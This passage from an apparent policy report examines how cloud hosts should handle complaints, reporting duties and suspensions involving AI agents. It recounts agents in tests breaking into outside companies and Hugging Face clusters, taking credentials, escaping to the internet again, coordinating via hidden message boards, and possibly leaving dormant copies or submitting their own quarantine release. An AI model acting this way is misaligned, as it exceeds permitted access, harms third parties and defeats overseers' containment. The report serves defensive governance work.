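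On DseWiki, the German programmers' site, the moderator could have supplied most of this on 2 June from the history of the edited pages, but would also have needed to know that Microsoft owned the addresses and where to send the complaint. Public registers list the owners of internet addresses, but few volunteers know how to use them. Van Eeten and colleagues recommended that AbuseHUB offer an easily found way to submit reports without contacting its staff first. A single form that forwards each complaint to the right cloud provider would help small websites in the same way.

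The complaint also has to reach the operator, which often has the best evidence but may not have looked at it. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside companies during tests, the earliest in April. Flores points out that the records had been on Anthropic's servers for about three months. If one of those companies had noticed the intrusion and complained to the host, and the host had forwarded the complaint, Anthropic could have found the right records much sooner.

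### How fast the desk must act

Abuse desks have usually worked on a timescale of days. The ISP in *Let Me Out!* did not quarantine anyone at weekends, and even in the Mirai trial the median quarantined customer took 26 hours to remove the infection. The agents that broke into Hugging Face took over several clusters in less than half that time.

The benefit of a host answering a complaint within an hour rather than a day depends on how early the victim notices the problem. A faster response would have made no difference at Hugging Face, which stopped the intruders itself. On DseWiki, even a host that was slow to respond would have had time to act.

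A sensible rule would therefore set different deadlines for different steps. The host's software can save the relevant records within minutes of receiving a complaint, before a short-lived sandbox disappears, and this does the tenant little harm if the complaint proves false. If the complaint describes an attack in progress and the host's records show matching traffic, someone should look at it within about an hour, even at night or on a weekend. A complaint about unwanted edits or excessive visits can usually wait until the next working day. Data a few weeks old is useless for cleaning up infections, according to the AbuseHUB evaluation, though it may still help the victim find out who was responsible.

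A host could gain time to decide by quarantining the server instead of deleting it. It would block most outgoing traffic but leave the programs and files in place for the operator to examine. Livingood and colleagues call a quarantine "leaky" if it blocks only harmful destinations. If an agent is overloading one website, for example, the host could block traffic to that website and leave the rest of the tenant's business running.

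Hosts would need to change how they release customers from quarantine, though. Letting household customers release themselves worked well: 71% of those who did so after their first quarantine had removed the infection, compared with 75% of those whom staff released. But an agent with access to its operator's cloud account could fill in the release form itself. Livingood and colleagues warned in 2012 that an ISP might need to check that the user, not the malware, was asking for release. A host should ask a named person to confirm the request by telephone.

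### False and automated complaints

A business could file a false complaint to get a competitor's server switched off, and AI makes it easy to write a thousand convincing ones. A provider that spent half an hour checking each of 2,000 complaints a day would need 125 people working eight-hour shifts.

Unlike the ISPs that relied on outsiders' lists, the host can compare the complaint with its own traffic records, and its software can do so without reading any content. If the server sent nothing to the complainant's address at the stated time, the complaint is probably false or mistaken. Attackers can forge the source address of some floods, so an honest victim may blame the wrong host. The check would clear the innocent tenant in that case too.

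Traffic records that match the complaint prove only that the two machines were in contact. The rival could wait for one of the shop agent's ordinary visits and then report it as an attack. Someone at the provider still has to compare the volume of traffic with the alleged damage and, unless the case is urgent, hear the tenant's side before restricting the server.

Requiring a second complaint before acting would be a poor way to filter reports. Some Dutch ISPs used to act only when two independent sources reported the same customer. Van Eeten and colleagues calculated that this rule discarded more than 90% of the reports, because an infected machine typically had less than a 1% chance of appearing in two sources. DseWiki had one active moderator, so it might never have produced a second complaint.

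The desk should give more weight to complaints from senders whose earlier complaints proved correct. Jhaveri and colleagues describe Web of Trust, a service that weights users' reports this way and produces accurate ratings of websites. The desk should still consider good evidence from first-time senders. It can merge duplicates, limit the number of unverified complaints from one sender and stop accepting reports from people who repeatedly invent them. Legislators could also make knowingly false complaints punishable, as US copyright law makes senders liable for damage caused by knowingly false takedown notices.

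### What the large clouds promise

The acceptable-use policies of AWS and Google Cloud are agreements with their customers, not promises to the owner of a damaged website. AWS's policy sets no deadline for an investigation.

A legal duty could fill this gap without requiring the host to monitor anyone. The host would have to acknowledge each complaint, save the matching records, forward credible complaints to the tenant unless doing so would help a criminal, and decide within a set time whether to act. It would then tell the complainant whether the activity had come from its network and whether the activity had stopped. The host could answer both questions without naming the tenant, which would protect the tenant's privacy.

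Regulators would also need a way to tell a working abuse desk from one that only sends automatic replies. They could send test complaints, as the researchers did with the 22 hosting services, and require hosts to publish how many complaints they receive, how many they uphold and how long they take. A low number of upheld complaints could mean either well-behaved tenants or a careless desk, so the test complaints would be the better measure. In the AbuseHUB report, van Eeten and colleagues recommended publishing figures on abuse because customers cannot reward a careful provider they can't tell from a lax one.

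## Reporting to authorities and to other companies

Once an abuse desk has confirmed a complaint, others besides the complainant and the tenant could use its findings. The police may want to find the operator, the model service may be able to stop the agent's other copies, and the agent's next target may still have time to protect itself. Several laws already require companies to report what they know about crimes and security failures. Some of these laws cover compute providers, though legislators did not have agents in mind.

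### Reporting duties in other fields

For years, a US federal statute, 18 U.S.C. 2258A, has required cloud companies and others that offer communication, storage or processing services to the public to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). NCMEC, a non-profit, passes the reports to the police. The duty begins only when a company has actual knowledge of the material, and the statute expressly does not require anyone to search for it.

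The table compares this duty with four others. NIS2 is the European Union's main cybersecurity directive, and its nearest US counterpart is CIRCIA, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act.

| Duty | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Protection for the company | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US child-abuse material reports | Actual knowledge of apparent abuse material | NCMEC | As soon as reasonably possible | No liability for reporting, except for malice, recklessness and the like | NCMEC and the police may share reports only for listed purposes |
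| US banks' suspicious activity reports | Reason to suspect a crime, usually involving $5,000 or more | Financial Crimes Enforcement Network | 30 days, or 60 if there is no suspect | No liability for reporting | The bank may not tell the customer |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Suspicion of a crime that threatens someone's life or safety | Police or courts of the country concerned | Promptly | None in the article | None in the article |
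| EU NIS2 directive | A significant incident affecting the company's own services | National response team or regulator | Warning in 24 hours, report in 72, final report in a month | Reporting does not in itself increase liability | The authority may inform the public if necessary |
| US CIRCIA (not yet in force) | A substantial cyber incident at a critical infrastructure company, or a ransom payment | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | 72 hours, or 24 for a ransom payment | Nobody may sue over a report or use it as evidence | Exempt from freedom-of-information requests |

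Only Article 18 comes close to requiring hosts to report a tenant's agent. It applies to all hosting services, including clouds, and covers crimes that may be about to happen. If a host learned that a tenant's agent was attacking a hospital's emergency systems, it would probably have to tell the police. A host would not have to report the DseWiki edits or the break-in at Hugging Face, because neither put anyone in danger.

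NIS2 also applies to cloud companies, but it concerns damage to their own services. A provider could have to report an agent that escapes from its sandbox and disrupts the host, but normally not one that attacks a third party from a working server, however much harm it does. CIRCIA follows the same pattern, so in a case like the July intrusion the reporting duty would fall on the company that was broken into, not on the hosts that the agents used on the way.

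CIRCIA's detailed rules are also late. Congress passed the act in 2022, and CISA missed the statutory deadline for the rules, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). Paubox's *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House* (2026) reports that CISA sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026. It was still waiting for review on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026).

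Two features of bank reporting would work badly for AI agents. Banks have up to 30 days to report suspicious activity, which is far too long when an agent can break into a company within hours. Banks are also forbidden to warn the customer, because a money launderer would move the money. A similar secrecy rule for hosts would have to leave them some discretion, since an honest operator needs to know that its agent is misbehaving.

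### How many reports anyone uses

NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and marked about 64,000 of them as urgent. The total fell to 20.5 million in 2024, partly because companies could now combine reports about the same event. NCMEC classed about half of the reports that companies sent in 2022 as "informational", meaning they contained too little for the police to act on or concerned images already circulating widely.

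Researchers at Stanford University interviewed police officers and staff at companies and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) for *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn, Thiel and colleagues, 2024). Officers said they had more reports than they could investigate and no good way to pick out the important ones. Two reports could look alike even though only one led to a child in danger. Companies often left useful fields in their reports blank.

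A single cloud company can produce a flood of reports. Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that NCMEC had received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, most of them from Amazon, which had scanned data it collected to train AI models. NCMEC could not act on Amazon's reports because Amazon did not say where the material came from.

A reporting duty can also produce too few reports. In 2023 Google filed about 1.47 million reports of suspected child sexual abuse material, and Apple filed 267. Apple was not breaking the law. It did not scan its customers' stored photographs, so it knew of little to report. A similar duty for agents would fall hardest on the hosts that monitor most, and might lead some of them to monitor less.

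Banks must look for suspicious activity, and US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, published a survey of 19 banks that had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed more than 640,000 reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4% of reports. The 4% figure understates the reports' value, since investigators can search the whole database without contacting the bank, and the institute has an interest in lighter rules. Even so, the figure suggests that most reports produce no results.

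Banks over-report because they risk a large fine for missing a crime and nothing for filing a useless report. A company that considers only its own costs will file whenever

p × F > c

where p is the chance that the case is real and a regulator punishes the company for its silence, F is the fine and c is the cost of filing. If a report takes $200 of staff time and the fine is $2 million, it pays to report anything with more than a one in 10,000 chance of causing trouble. The economist Előd Takáts modelled the consequences in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). Beyond a certain point, higher fines make the reports less informative, because banks report nearly everything and the government can no longer tell which cases worried them. Takáts recommended lower fines and suggested charging banks for each report.

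The hypothetical detector described earlier raised about 1,090 alerts a day for a provider with a million tenants. If ten such providers forwarded every alert, they would send about four million reports a year, nearly as many as all US financial institutions file combined. Providers should therefore have to report a case only after a person has checked it.

### Who has to report an agent incident now

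The AI laws that US states passed in 2025 and 2026 make model developers responsible for reporting. California's law requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, according to the text published by CounselStack. If anyone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours. A frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations.

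The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers the theft or alteration of a model's parameters, or a loss of control over the model, if someone dies or is injured as a result. It also covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if the deception makes such a catastrophe materially more likely and was not provoked by a test designed to do so. The agents at Hugging Face injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report them only if their behaviour met this last condition, and whether it did is debatable.

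New York's RAISE Act shortens the deadline to 72 hours and applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). The act and a similar Illinois law take effect on 1 January 2027. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* notes that all three states require incident reports.

A cloud company can fall under these laws only as a developer. Google has to report certain incidents involving its own Gemini models, but has no such duty when a tenant runs someone else's open-weight model on Google's chips. California lets members of the public report critical safety incidents to the same office, so a host could report them voluntarily.

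European law has a similar gap. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, although the EU has postponed the main high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that a security breach does not trigger this duty unless it causes harm. If an attacker took control of an agent, no one would have to report it until the agent had done serious damage.

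### The AI Incident Reporting Act

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Republican Nathaniel Moran, would lower that threshold considerably. The Secretary of Commerce would designate the models and developers it covers. A developer would have to report within seven days of when it knew, or reasonably believed, that one of its models had tried to evade human oversight, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems, among other things, even if no harm had occurred. The Secretary would set shorter deadlines for reporting continuing dangers and tell congressional leaders about them within 48 hours.

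To make honest reporting safe for developers, the bill would bar courts and regulators from using a report against the developer that filed it, although they could act on evidence they found independently. A developer that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $2 million for each day of the violation.

OpenAI's staff discovered the takeover of the package store on 5 July. If the takeover was reportable, the company's report would have been due on 12 July, while the agents were inside Hugging Face. But the bill exempts behaviour that appears solely because a test was designed to provoke it, if the model is not in ordinary use and would not behave similarly there. OpenAI could have argued that a hacking test fell under this exemption. A prompt report would have gone to the Commerce Department, which would have had no reason at that stage to warn Hugging Face.

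The bill refers to compute providers only by implication. Developers would also have to report near misses, such as a serious incident that was avoided only because a third party intervened. A compute provider that shut down an agent in time would be such a third party. Only the developer would have to report the near miss, but it might never learn of it unless the provider told it.

Two later bills also concentrate on developers. The FRONTIER Act would set a 72-hour reporting deadline, and three of its four reporting triggers require no harm, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. It would also override state rules on incident reporting, according to BillTrack50. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to companies with at least $500 million in annual AI revenue and generally to models that took at least $100 million worth of computing to develop. Those companies would have to report incidents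 and be able to shut their models down, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House AI kill switch bill unveiled*.

Moran's bill went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce on 25 June, and LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) records no progress since. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### The Cloud Security Act

The Cloud Security Act deals more directly with what a host may report than any other federal proposal of 2026. Its sponsors, Democrat Josh Gottheimer and Republican John Moolenaar, announced it on 26 June. It was introduced and referred to the Judiciary Committee on 30 June (U.S. House of Representatives, *Cloud Security Act*, 2026).

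The bill addresses an obstacle in the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Section 2702 generally bars companies that offer storage or processing to the public from volunteering customers' content or account records to the government. The exceptions include, for example, emergencies that threaten someone's life, child-abuse reports, and disclosures needed to protect the company's own rights or property. A host that only suspects a customer of misusing its chips may not fit any of them. The bill would add an exception allowing hosts to notify the Department of Commerce about customers associated with foreign adversaries.

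Accounts differ on what the bill requires. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), a press release from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office, describes the reports as voluntary but quotes Moolenaar as saying the bill will "require" companies to verify their users' identity. The bill's official title, which includes the phrase "exceptions for notifications", supports the voluntary reading. Moolenaar's description better fits an earlier draft from the U.S. House of Representatives, which would have required cloud companies to verify foreign customers and alert the intelligence agencies and CISA about certain ones.

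The bill would help with misbehaving agents only when the customer's nationality or connections brought them under its exception. It would not have helped in July, because OpenAI is American. Legislators could widen the exception to cover any tenant whose machine appears to be attacking others. This would require only a small change to the text, but it would affect privacy more, because hosts could then volunteer information about their domestic customers too.

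The 1986 law's ban on disclosing account records, as distinct from content, covers only disclosures to the government. Under that law, a US host may therefore tell OpenAI which account attacked Hugging Face more freely than it may tell the Commerce Department, though contracts and other privacy laws may still stop it.

A second US law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, lets companies share technical signs of an attack with one another and with the government, and protects them from lawsuits if they first remove irrelevant personal information. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that a temporary extension keeps this protection in place only until 11 December 2026. Geller (2026) reports in *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* that associations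 of infrastructure companies have asked for another ten years, citing threats from AI. Renewing the law would probably do more for cooperation between hosts than passing the Cloud Security Act.

Companies that keep evidence also need legal protection. Congress has passed the Safe Cloud Storage Act, which shields cloud companies from most lawsuits when they store child-abuse evidence for the police. The bill had reached the President by 25 November (Newsroom America, 2026). Bureaucracy Times' *The Safe Cloud Storage Act's "Approved Vendors" Are Approved by Nobody* (2026) objects that a company can become an "approved vendor" with a contract and a letter of notification, without government certification.

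### Warning other companies

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose a permanent channel for such warnings, the Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange. Model developers, cloud platforms and other companies that agents depend on would send it signs of malicious agents. The exchange would combine them, alert those at risk and coordinate the response. Industry would run it to benefit the public as well as its members.

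Its model is the Global Signal Exchange, which Google launched in 2024 to fight fraud. The exchange has grown from 40 million signals to more than 700 million, and about 60% of what it shares is new to the recipient. This shows that large rivals will pool data, but not that the data is useful. A scam website is also much easier to recognise than a malicious agent.

Existing information-sharing groups have gaps in their coverage. Most cybersecurity information-sharing centres in the United States serve a single industry, but agents attack across industries. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, admits only companies that build or deploy frontier models. Mittelsteadt and colleagues observe that this excludes cloud platforms, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft belong as developers, so it mainly excludes smaller hosts such as Modal and cloud companies outside the United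 States.

How much a host's reports could help would depend on how quickly it sent them. Mittelsteadt and colleagues rank evidence by how hard it is for an attacker to change. Internet addresses rank lowest, because an agent can switch them in moments, and habits of attack rank highest. A host that rents out plain servers has mostly addresses and times to report. But these details are useful for linking cases. The name of one server and an account at Organization 1 connected OpenAI to the intrusion at Hugging Face. An exchange of such details might have produced that match sooner, and Organization 1 could have checked its logs.

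Mittelsteadt and colleagues also want a common standard for public alerts. They complain that OpenAI publishes misuse reports only every few months, and that Anthropic and Google name the product in their alerts but not the model version. They acknowledge that a malicious agent could also read the alerts and change its tactics. That is a reason to warn the affected companies privately before publishing.

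### What a useful report contains

In September 2026, Pustozerova and colleagues used input from 23 experts to propose what a report about a compromised agent should record. Their list has 17 elements, including the agent's messages and reasoning, the data it read and changed, the tools available to it and those it used, who delegated the task, and how much freedom it had by design and in practice. They designed the format for agents that somebody has attacked, but think it could also describe cases like OpenAI's.

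A host that only rents out servers could supply almost none of the items on this list. The operator and the model service hold the messages, the reasoning and the tool records, so the host's report should be short and should prompt them to save those records. The list also includes the authentication tokens that the agent used, and an intruder who read the report could use any that still worked. Any company that files a report should cancel the tokens first, or identify them without printing them.

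Pustozerova and colleagues distinguish what a company should log from what it should disclose. An attacker might break into a rival's agent to force a report that reveals the rival's secrets. The researchers suggest that widely circulated reports use standard categories instead of free text, and that investigators and courts receive fuller versions.

In this invented example, the bicycle shop's server has begun to attack a hospital, and the host is writing to the police and the model service.

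| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the provider observed | Between 22:00 and 04:00 UTC, one server made 41,200 short connections to the login address of a hospital's appointment system. It had never contacted the hospital before. Its traffic to a model service tripled in the same hours. |
| What others told the provider | The hospital's log shows three successful logins among thousands of failures. The customer, reached by telephone, says she runs a price-comparison agent on the server and ordered nothing of this kind. |
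| What the provider infers | A program, not a person, made the connections (high confidence: about two a second for six hours). An AI agent was directing it (moderate confidence: the model traffic rose at the same time). Somebody had hijacked the agent (low confidence: nobody has examined the server). |
| What the provider does not know | What the agent's prompts said, whether anyone copied patient data, and whether related agents are running elsewhere. |
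| What the provider has done | Saved the traffic and account records at 04:12. Blocked traffic to the hospital at 04:20 and left the server's files untouched. |
| What the provider asks for | From the model service: save this account's prompts and check for other agents. From the police: a legal order if they need the customer's name or further records. |

The ROME case shows why facts and inferences belong in separate rows. The developers first suspected an outside break-in. If they had reported one, investigators would have looked for an intruder who did not exist, but the times and addresses in the report would have been correct regardless of the cause. Stating a confidence level also counters the "crying wolf" problem, because the recipient can see how sure the provider is of each case.

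The cloud provider does not give the model service the customer's name, because the service can identify its own customer from the server's address and the times. The hospital needs to know only that the attack has stopped and what to look for in its own systems.

### Compulsory or voluntary

The argument for mandatory reporting is that companies have disclosed little voluntarily. The hosts in the July case have published almost nothing about what they noticed, and Reuters' sources say OpenAI withheld news of the DseWiki episode for weeks. A company that reports an embarrassing incident while its competitors keep quiet looks worse than they do, so each has a reason to wait. The US government relied on voluntary cooperation over cyberattacks for years, and SC Media traces CIRCIA to concern after major attacks such as those on SolarWinds and Colonial Pipeline. Rep. Nathaniel Moran's office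 makes the same argument for AI in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, objecting that the United States has no formal mechanism for learning when something goes wrong.

Supporters of voluntary reporting expect it to produce better reports, because a company that faces no fine has no reason to protect itself by sending in many doubtful cases. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a national hub to which companies could report AI failures, near misses and security weaknesses, modeled on existing aviation and cybersecurity systems. Companies can also voluntarily report things that no statute would define in advance, such as OpenAI's discovery in May that an agent had internet access it should not have had. A law that punishes only those who know and stay silent would also give companies a reason to avoid finding out. A law that tried to fix this by ordering hosts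 to search would run into constitutional limits, which the section on privacy discusses.

Pustozerova and colleagues point to the EU's rules on aviation incidents, which require some reports and invite others, remove identifying details and largely protect the people who report from punishment. The comparison has limits, because pilots and air-traffic controllers are trained professionals who can recognise a near miss, while a host looking at encrypted traffic often can't recognise the equivalent.

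A similar split would suit compute providers. Reporting could be compulsory when a credible complaint and the host's own records together show that a tenant's machine has broken into someone else's system or endangered someone's life. An initial report within 72 hours would match NIS2 and CIRCIA, though the host should warn the victim and the model service at once. Reporting less certain cases would remain voluntary, with legal protection for reports made in good faith. The host could not avoid the duty by declining to monitor, because the complaint would oblige it to check. An automated alert alone would never make a report compulsory.

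Such a rule would leave some incidents unreported, since a host would not have to report anything unless someone complained to it. It would also add to reporting duties that already overlap. In Europe, one attack could require separate reports under NIS2, the Digital Services Act and data protection law. In the United States, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, has said that "a lot of attention" went into fitting CIRCIA to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The simplest way to cover agents would be to add a few fields to a form that hosts' security teams already use. CISA expanded its voluntary incident form in November to collect more detail about attackers' methods, and it could add questions about whether an AI agent appeared to be involved and how the company knew.

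## Suspending a tenant or shutting down an agent

The host can stop an agent that is still running, whereas a report to the police or a model service does not. Large cloud providers' contracts already let them suspend customers. But one account often holds much more than the agent, so a host that can only close whole accounts will either harm innocent users or wait too long to act.

### From a warning to a closed account

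A compute provider has six main options. The table lists them roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Step | What it stops | What it breaks for innocent users | How easily the provider can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the operator | Nothing directly, but an honest operator can then stop the agent | Nothing | It cannot take back a warning that reached a criminal |
| Slow the server down | Floods of requests and mass scanning | Other programs on the server become slow | In seconds |
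| Cut network access, to one address or to all | Attacks on outsiders | Little if it blocks one address; every online service on the server if it blocks all | In seconds, though some interrupted jobs must start again |
| Freeze the server and preserve the evidence | Everything the agent does on that server | Everything else on that server | In minutes, if the provider has kept the memory and disks |
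| Revoke credentials (passwords and keys) | Any action that needs them | Every program that uses the same ones | Slowly, because the tenant must install new ones in each program |
| Terminate the account | Everything the tenant runs at that provider | All the tenant's services | Perhaps never, once the provider has deleted the data |

Each step fails against some agents. Slowing traffic would have made no difference on DseWiki, where the agents made fewer than 80 edits an hour. Cutting network access protects third parties, but the agent can keep deleting files on its own server. A provider can revoke only the credentials it issued, so it could not have cancelled the 14 Hugging Face credentials that the agents found in July. The provider also has to end any temporary logins the agent has obtained, because these can keep working for hours after it cancels the key used to create them.

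Freezing a server preserves more evidence than switching it off, because a paused machine keeps the contents of its memory, which may include the agent's latest prompts. Repairs can also easily remove evidence. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that when staff rebuilt a crashed package store in July, they also cleared the message board the agents had been using to cooperate. The people leading the response did not yet know the board existed.

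### An agent on a hospital's account

Suppose a software company runs a hospital's appointment system on a rented cloud account. One server runs the scheduling software, another holds the database, and a third runs an agent that reminds patients of their appointments and fills cancelled slots. At 02:10 on a Monday, a laboratory complains that somebody at the account's internet address is trying thousands of passwords on its login page.

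All three servers share that address, but the provider's internal traffic records show that only the agent's server contacted the laboratory. At 02:20 an engineer blocks connections from that server to the laboratory, and the hospital notices nothing. Ten minutes later the agent starts contacting a second laboratory, so the engineer freezes its server. Some patients will now miss their reminders, but receptionists can still see the bookings.

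The database password is a harder problem, because the agent and the scheduling software both use it. If the agent has copied it to another machine, freezing the server will not protect the database. Revoking the password would leave the hospital without its appointment list until the software company installed a new password. The engineer can instead keep calling the company and, in the meantime, restrict the database to connections from the scheduling server, so that the password does not work from anywhere else.

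If the engineer had closed the whole account at 02:20, the hospital would have opened that morning without knowing which patients were coming. The provider might not have known that a hospital depended on the account, since its customer is the software company. Tenants can reduce this risk by telling the provider which servers are critical and giving it a phone number that is staffed at night. They can also run agents in a separate account with separate passwords, which the provider could close without affecting the hospital's system.

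### Acting quickly without being unfair

A provider that investigates first may let an attack run for hours. If it acts first, it may shut down an innocent business on the word of a rival. How sure it needs to be depends on how much damage the step itself would do. A step is worthwhile when

p × H > C

where p is the chance that the complaint is right, H is the harm the step would then prevent, and C is the harm it does to innocent people. Suppose that stopping an attack would save the victim $100,000. If blocking one address costs innocent users $1,000, the provider should block it when the complaint has more than a 1% chance of being right. If closing the account would cost them $80,000, the provider should be more than 80% sure. If closing it would cost them more than $100,000, no amount of certainty justifies it.

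Nobody can estimate these figures exactly during an incident, but the comparison shows why a provider can reasonably block one address before it investigates, and should not terminate an account until it has investigated.

A workable procedure would start with a short emergency hold. If a detailed complaint matches the host's traffic records and the attack is continuing, the engineer on duty takes the mildest step likely to stop it. The hold lapses after 24 hours unless a second person renews it. The host immediately tells the tenant what it did and why, but if it suspects a criminal is involved, it leaves out details that would help them. Within a few hours, someone with the authority to lift the hold hears the tenant's side. A tenant who still disagrees can appeal to an employee who took no part in the decision, and then to an outside body.

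OpenAI has a stricter rule for its own research, described in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When its monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This suits a company's own experiments, where a mistaken pause mostly delays its own work. A compute provider that applied the rule to every automated alert would mainly suspend innocent tenants, since only about 8% of alerts were correct in the earlier example of a provider with a million tenants.

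### Reasons and appeals under the Digital Services Act

European law already requires part of this procedure. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act covers all hosting services, including cloud services. A host that suspends a customer over illegal content or a breach of its terms must give "clear and specific" reasons by the time the suspension starts. It must describe the facts it relied on, name the law or contract term, disclose any use of automated tools and explain how the customer can challenge the decision.

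The right to appeal is narrower because Articles 20 and 21 apply only to online platforms, which spread their users' material to the public, and small platforms are mostly exempt. Article 20 gives customers at least six months to complain free of charge and forbids the platform to decide complaints by automated means alone. Article 21 adds access to an outside dispute body, whose decisions do not bind either side. A cloud company that suspended the server of a bicycle shop in Lyon would owe the shop an explanation but not an internal appeal.

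Even the duty to give reasons may not apply to agents, because the Act concerns "information" that customers provide, and lawyers could dispute whether an agent's attack on another computer counts. Legislators could settle this by extending both rights to any suspension of a rented server. They would also need to set deadlines in hours, because the Act only requires platforms to handle complaints in a "timely" way, and a hospital cannot wait weeks to get its appointment system back.

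### How companies have decided real suspensions

The best-known suspensions by cloud companies involved the conduct of people rather than AI agents, but they show how such decisions are made and contested. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS told the social network Parler that it would suspend its account the following night. AWS said that over several weeks it had reported to Parler 98 posts encouraging violence, and that it did not believe Parler could moderate such posts. It offered to preserve Parler's data and help move it elsewhere.

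Parler sued on 11 January. It argued that its contract entitled it to 30 days' notice and that AWS was favouring Twitter, a rival network and another AWS customer. Ten days later, Judge Barbara Rothstein refused to order AWS to restore the service, finding that the contract allowed AWS to act at once when a customer broke its rules. Parler returned with another host in mid-February. AWS had given reasons and some warning, but Parler had no independent appeal before it went offline. Five weeks without a website can put a small company out of business, even if it later wins in court.

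In 2025, Microsoft took longer to act and cut off only some of a customer's services. On 6 August, the Guardian and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military surveillance agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure. Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate. On 25 September, its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled certain storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said the investigators had found support for the reports in Microsoft's own business records, including records of the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands, without reading the customer's content.

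Microsoft kept providing its other services to the ministry, as a host might freeze one server and leave the rest of an account running. Employees who had campaigned against the contracts wanted Microsoft to end all of them. The seven-week investigation made the decision easier to defend, but the Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. An attacker could move an agent to another cloud much faster. A long investigation like Microsoft's would therefore suit a decision to terminate an account after the host had frozen the harmful server.

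Where there is no emergency, a supplier can give long notice. On 28 August 2026, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would stop supplying models to the coding tool Cursor, which SpaceX had acquired, and proposed 12 November as the last day. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the company doubted SpaceX would keep to its terms and was giving the longest notice in the contract. OpenAI was also cutting off a competitor, and such conflicts of interest are one reason to let an outsider review these decisions.

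### When copies run on several clouds

A host can shut down an agent only on its own machines. There is "no single plug to pull", as Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* puts it, because a powerful AI system runs across many computers. Suppose an agent has copies at five hosts, and each host has an independent 90% chance of finding its copy within the hour. The chance that all five find their copies is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. In the other 41% of cases, at least one copy survives and may be able to start new ones.

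If one host cuts off its copy of an agent at noon and the others wait until evening, the remaining copies have the afternoon to move elsewhere. But if the first host waits for the others, the attack continues. A reasonable compromise would be for each host to block the outgoing attack at once and for all of them to freeze the servers and revoke the credentials at an agreed time.

Providers should not restore service too soon. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) warns that a system that resists control may leave dormant copies behind, so responders have to remove the threat before they relax containment. OpenAI's experience in July is a small-scale example. Its staff rebuilt the package store and resumed hacking tests, but by 8 July the agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board.

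To act together, the hosts would need to share details such as addresses, file names and the account at the model service, so that each could recognise its copy of the agent. Someone would have to choose the time and check that every host had acted. The hosts would also need to communicate where the agents could not read their messages, since the July agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform. The threat-sharing exchange that Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose could supply the contacts, though it would also have to include small hosts and hosts abroad.

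*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025) proposes giving the coordinating role to a government agency. Developers of advanced models would have to notify the agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident, and it could then organise an emergency containment. That notice could come too late for the hosts, since the agents at Hugging Face took over several clusters in less than 24 hours.

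### RAND's emergency exercises

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has studied what a government could do if agents spread widely. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. They recommend that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it, and that governments track computing resources better. They also recommend that developers regularly practise their escalation plans and prepare ways to contain a model quickly, but warn that containment may fail if an AI has already gained control of significant resources.

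China has published the kind of scale that Somani and colleagues found missing. Its emergency guidelines for generative AI services, updated in September 2025, define four levels of severity, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). The guidelines are for companies that offer AI services, so they provide little direction for a host that only rents out servers.

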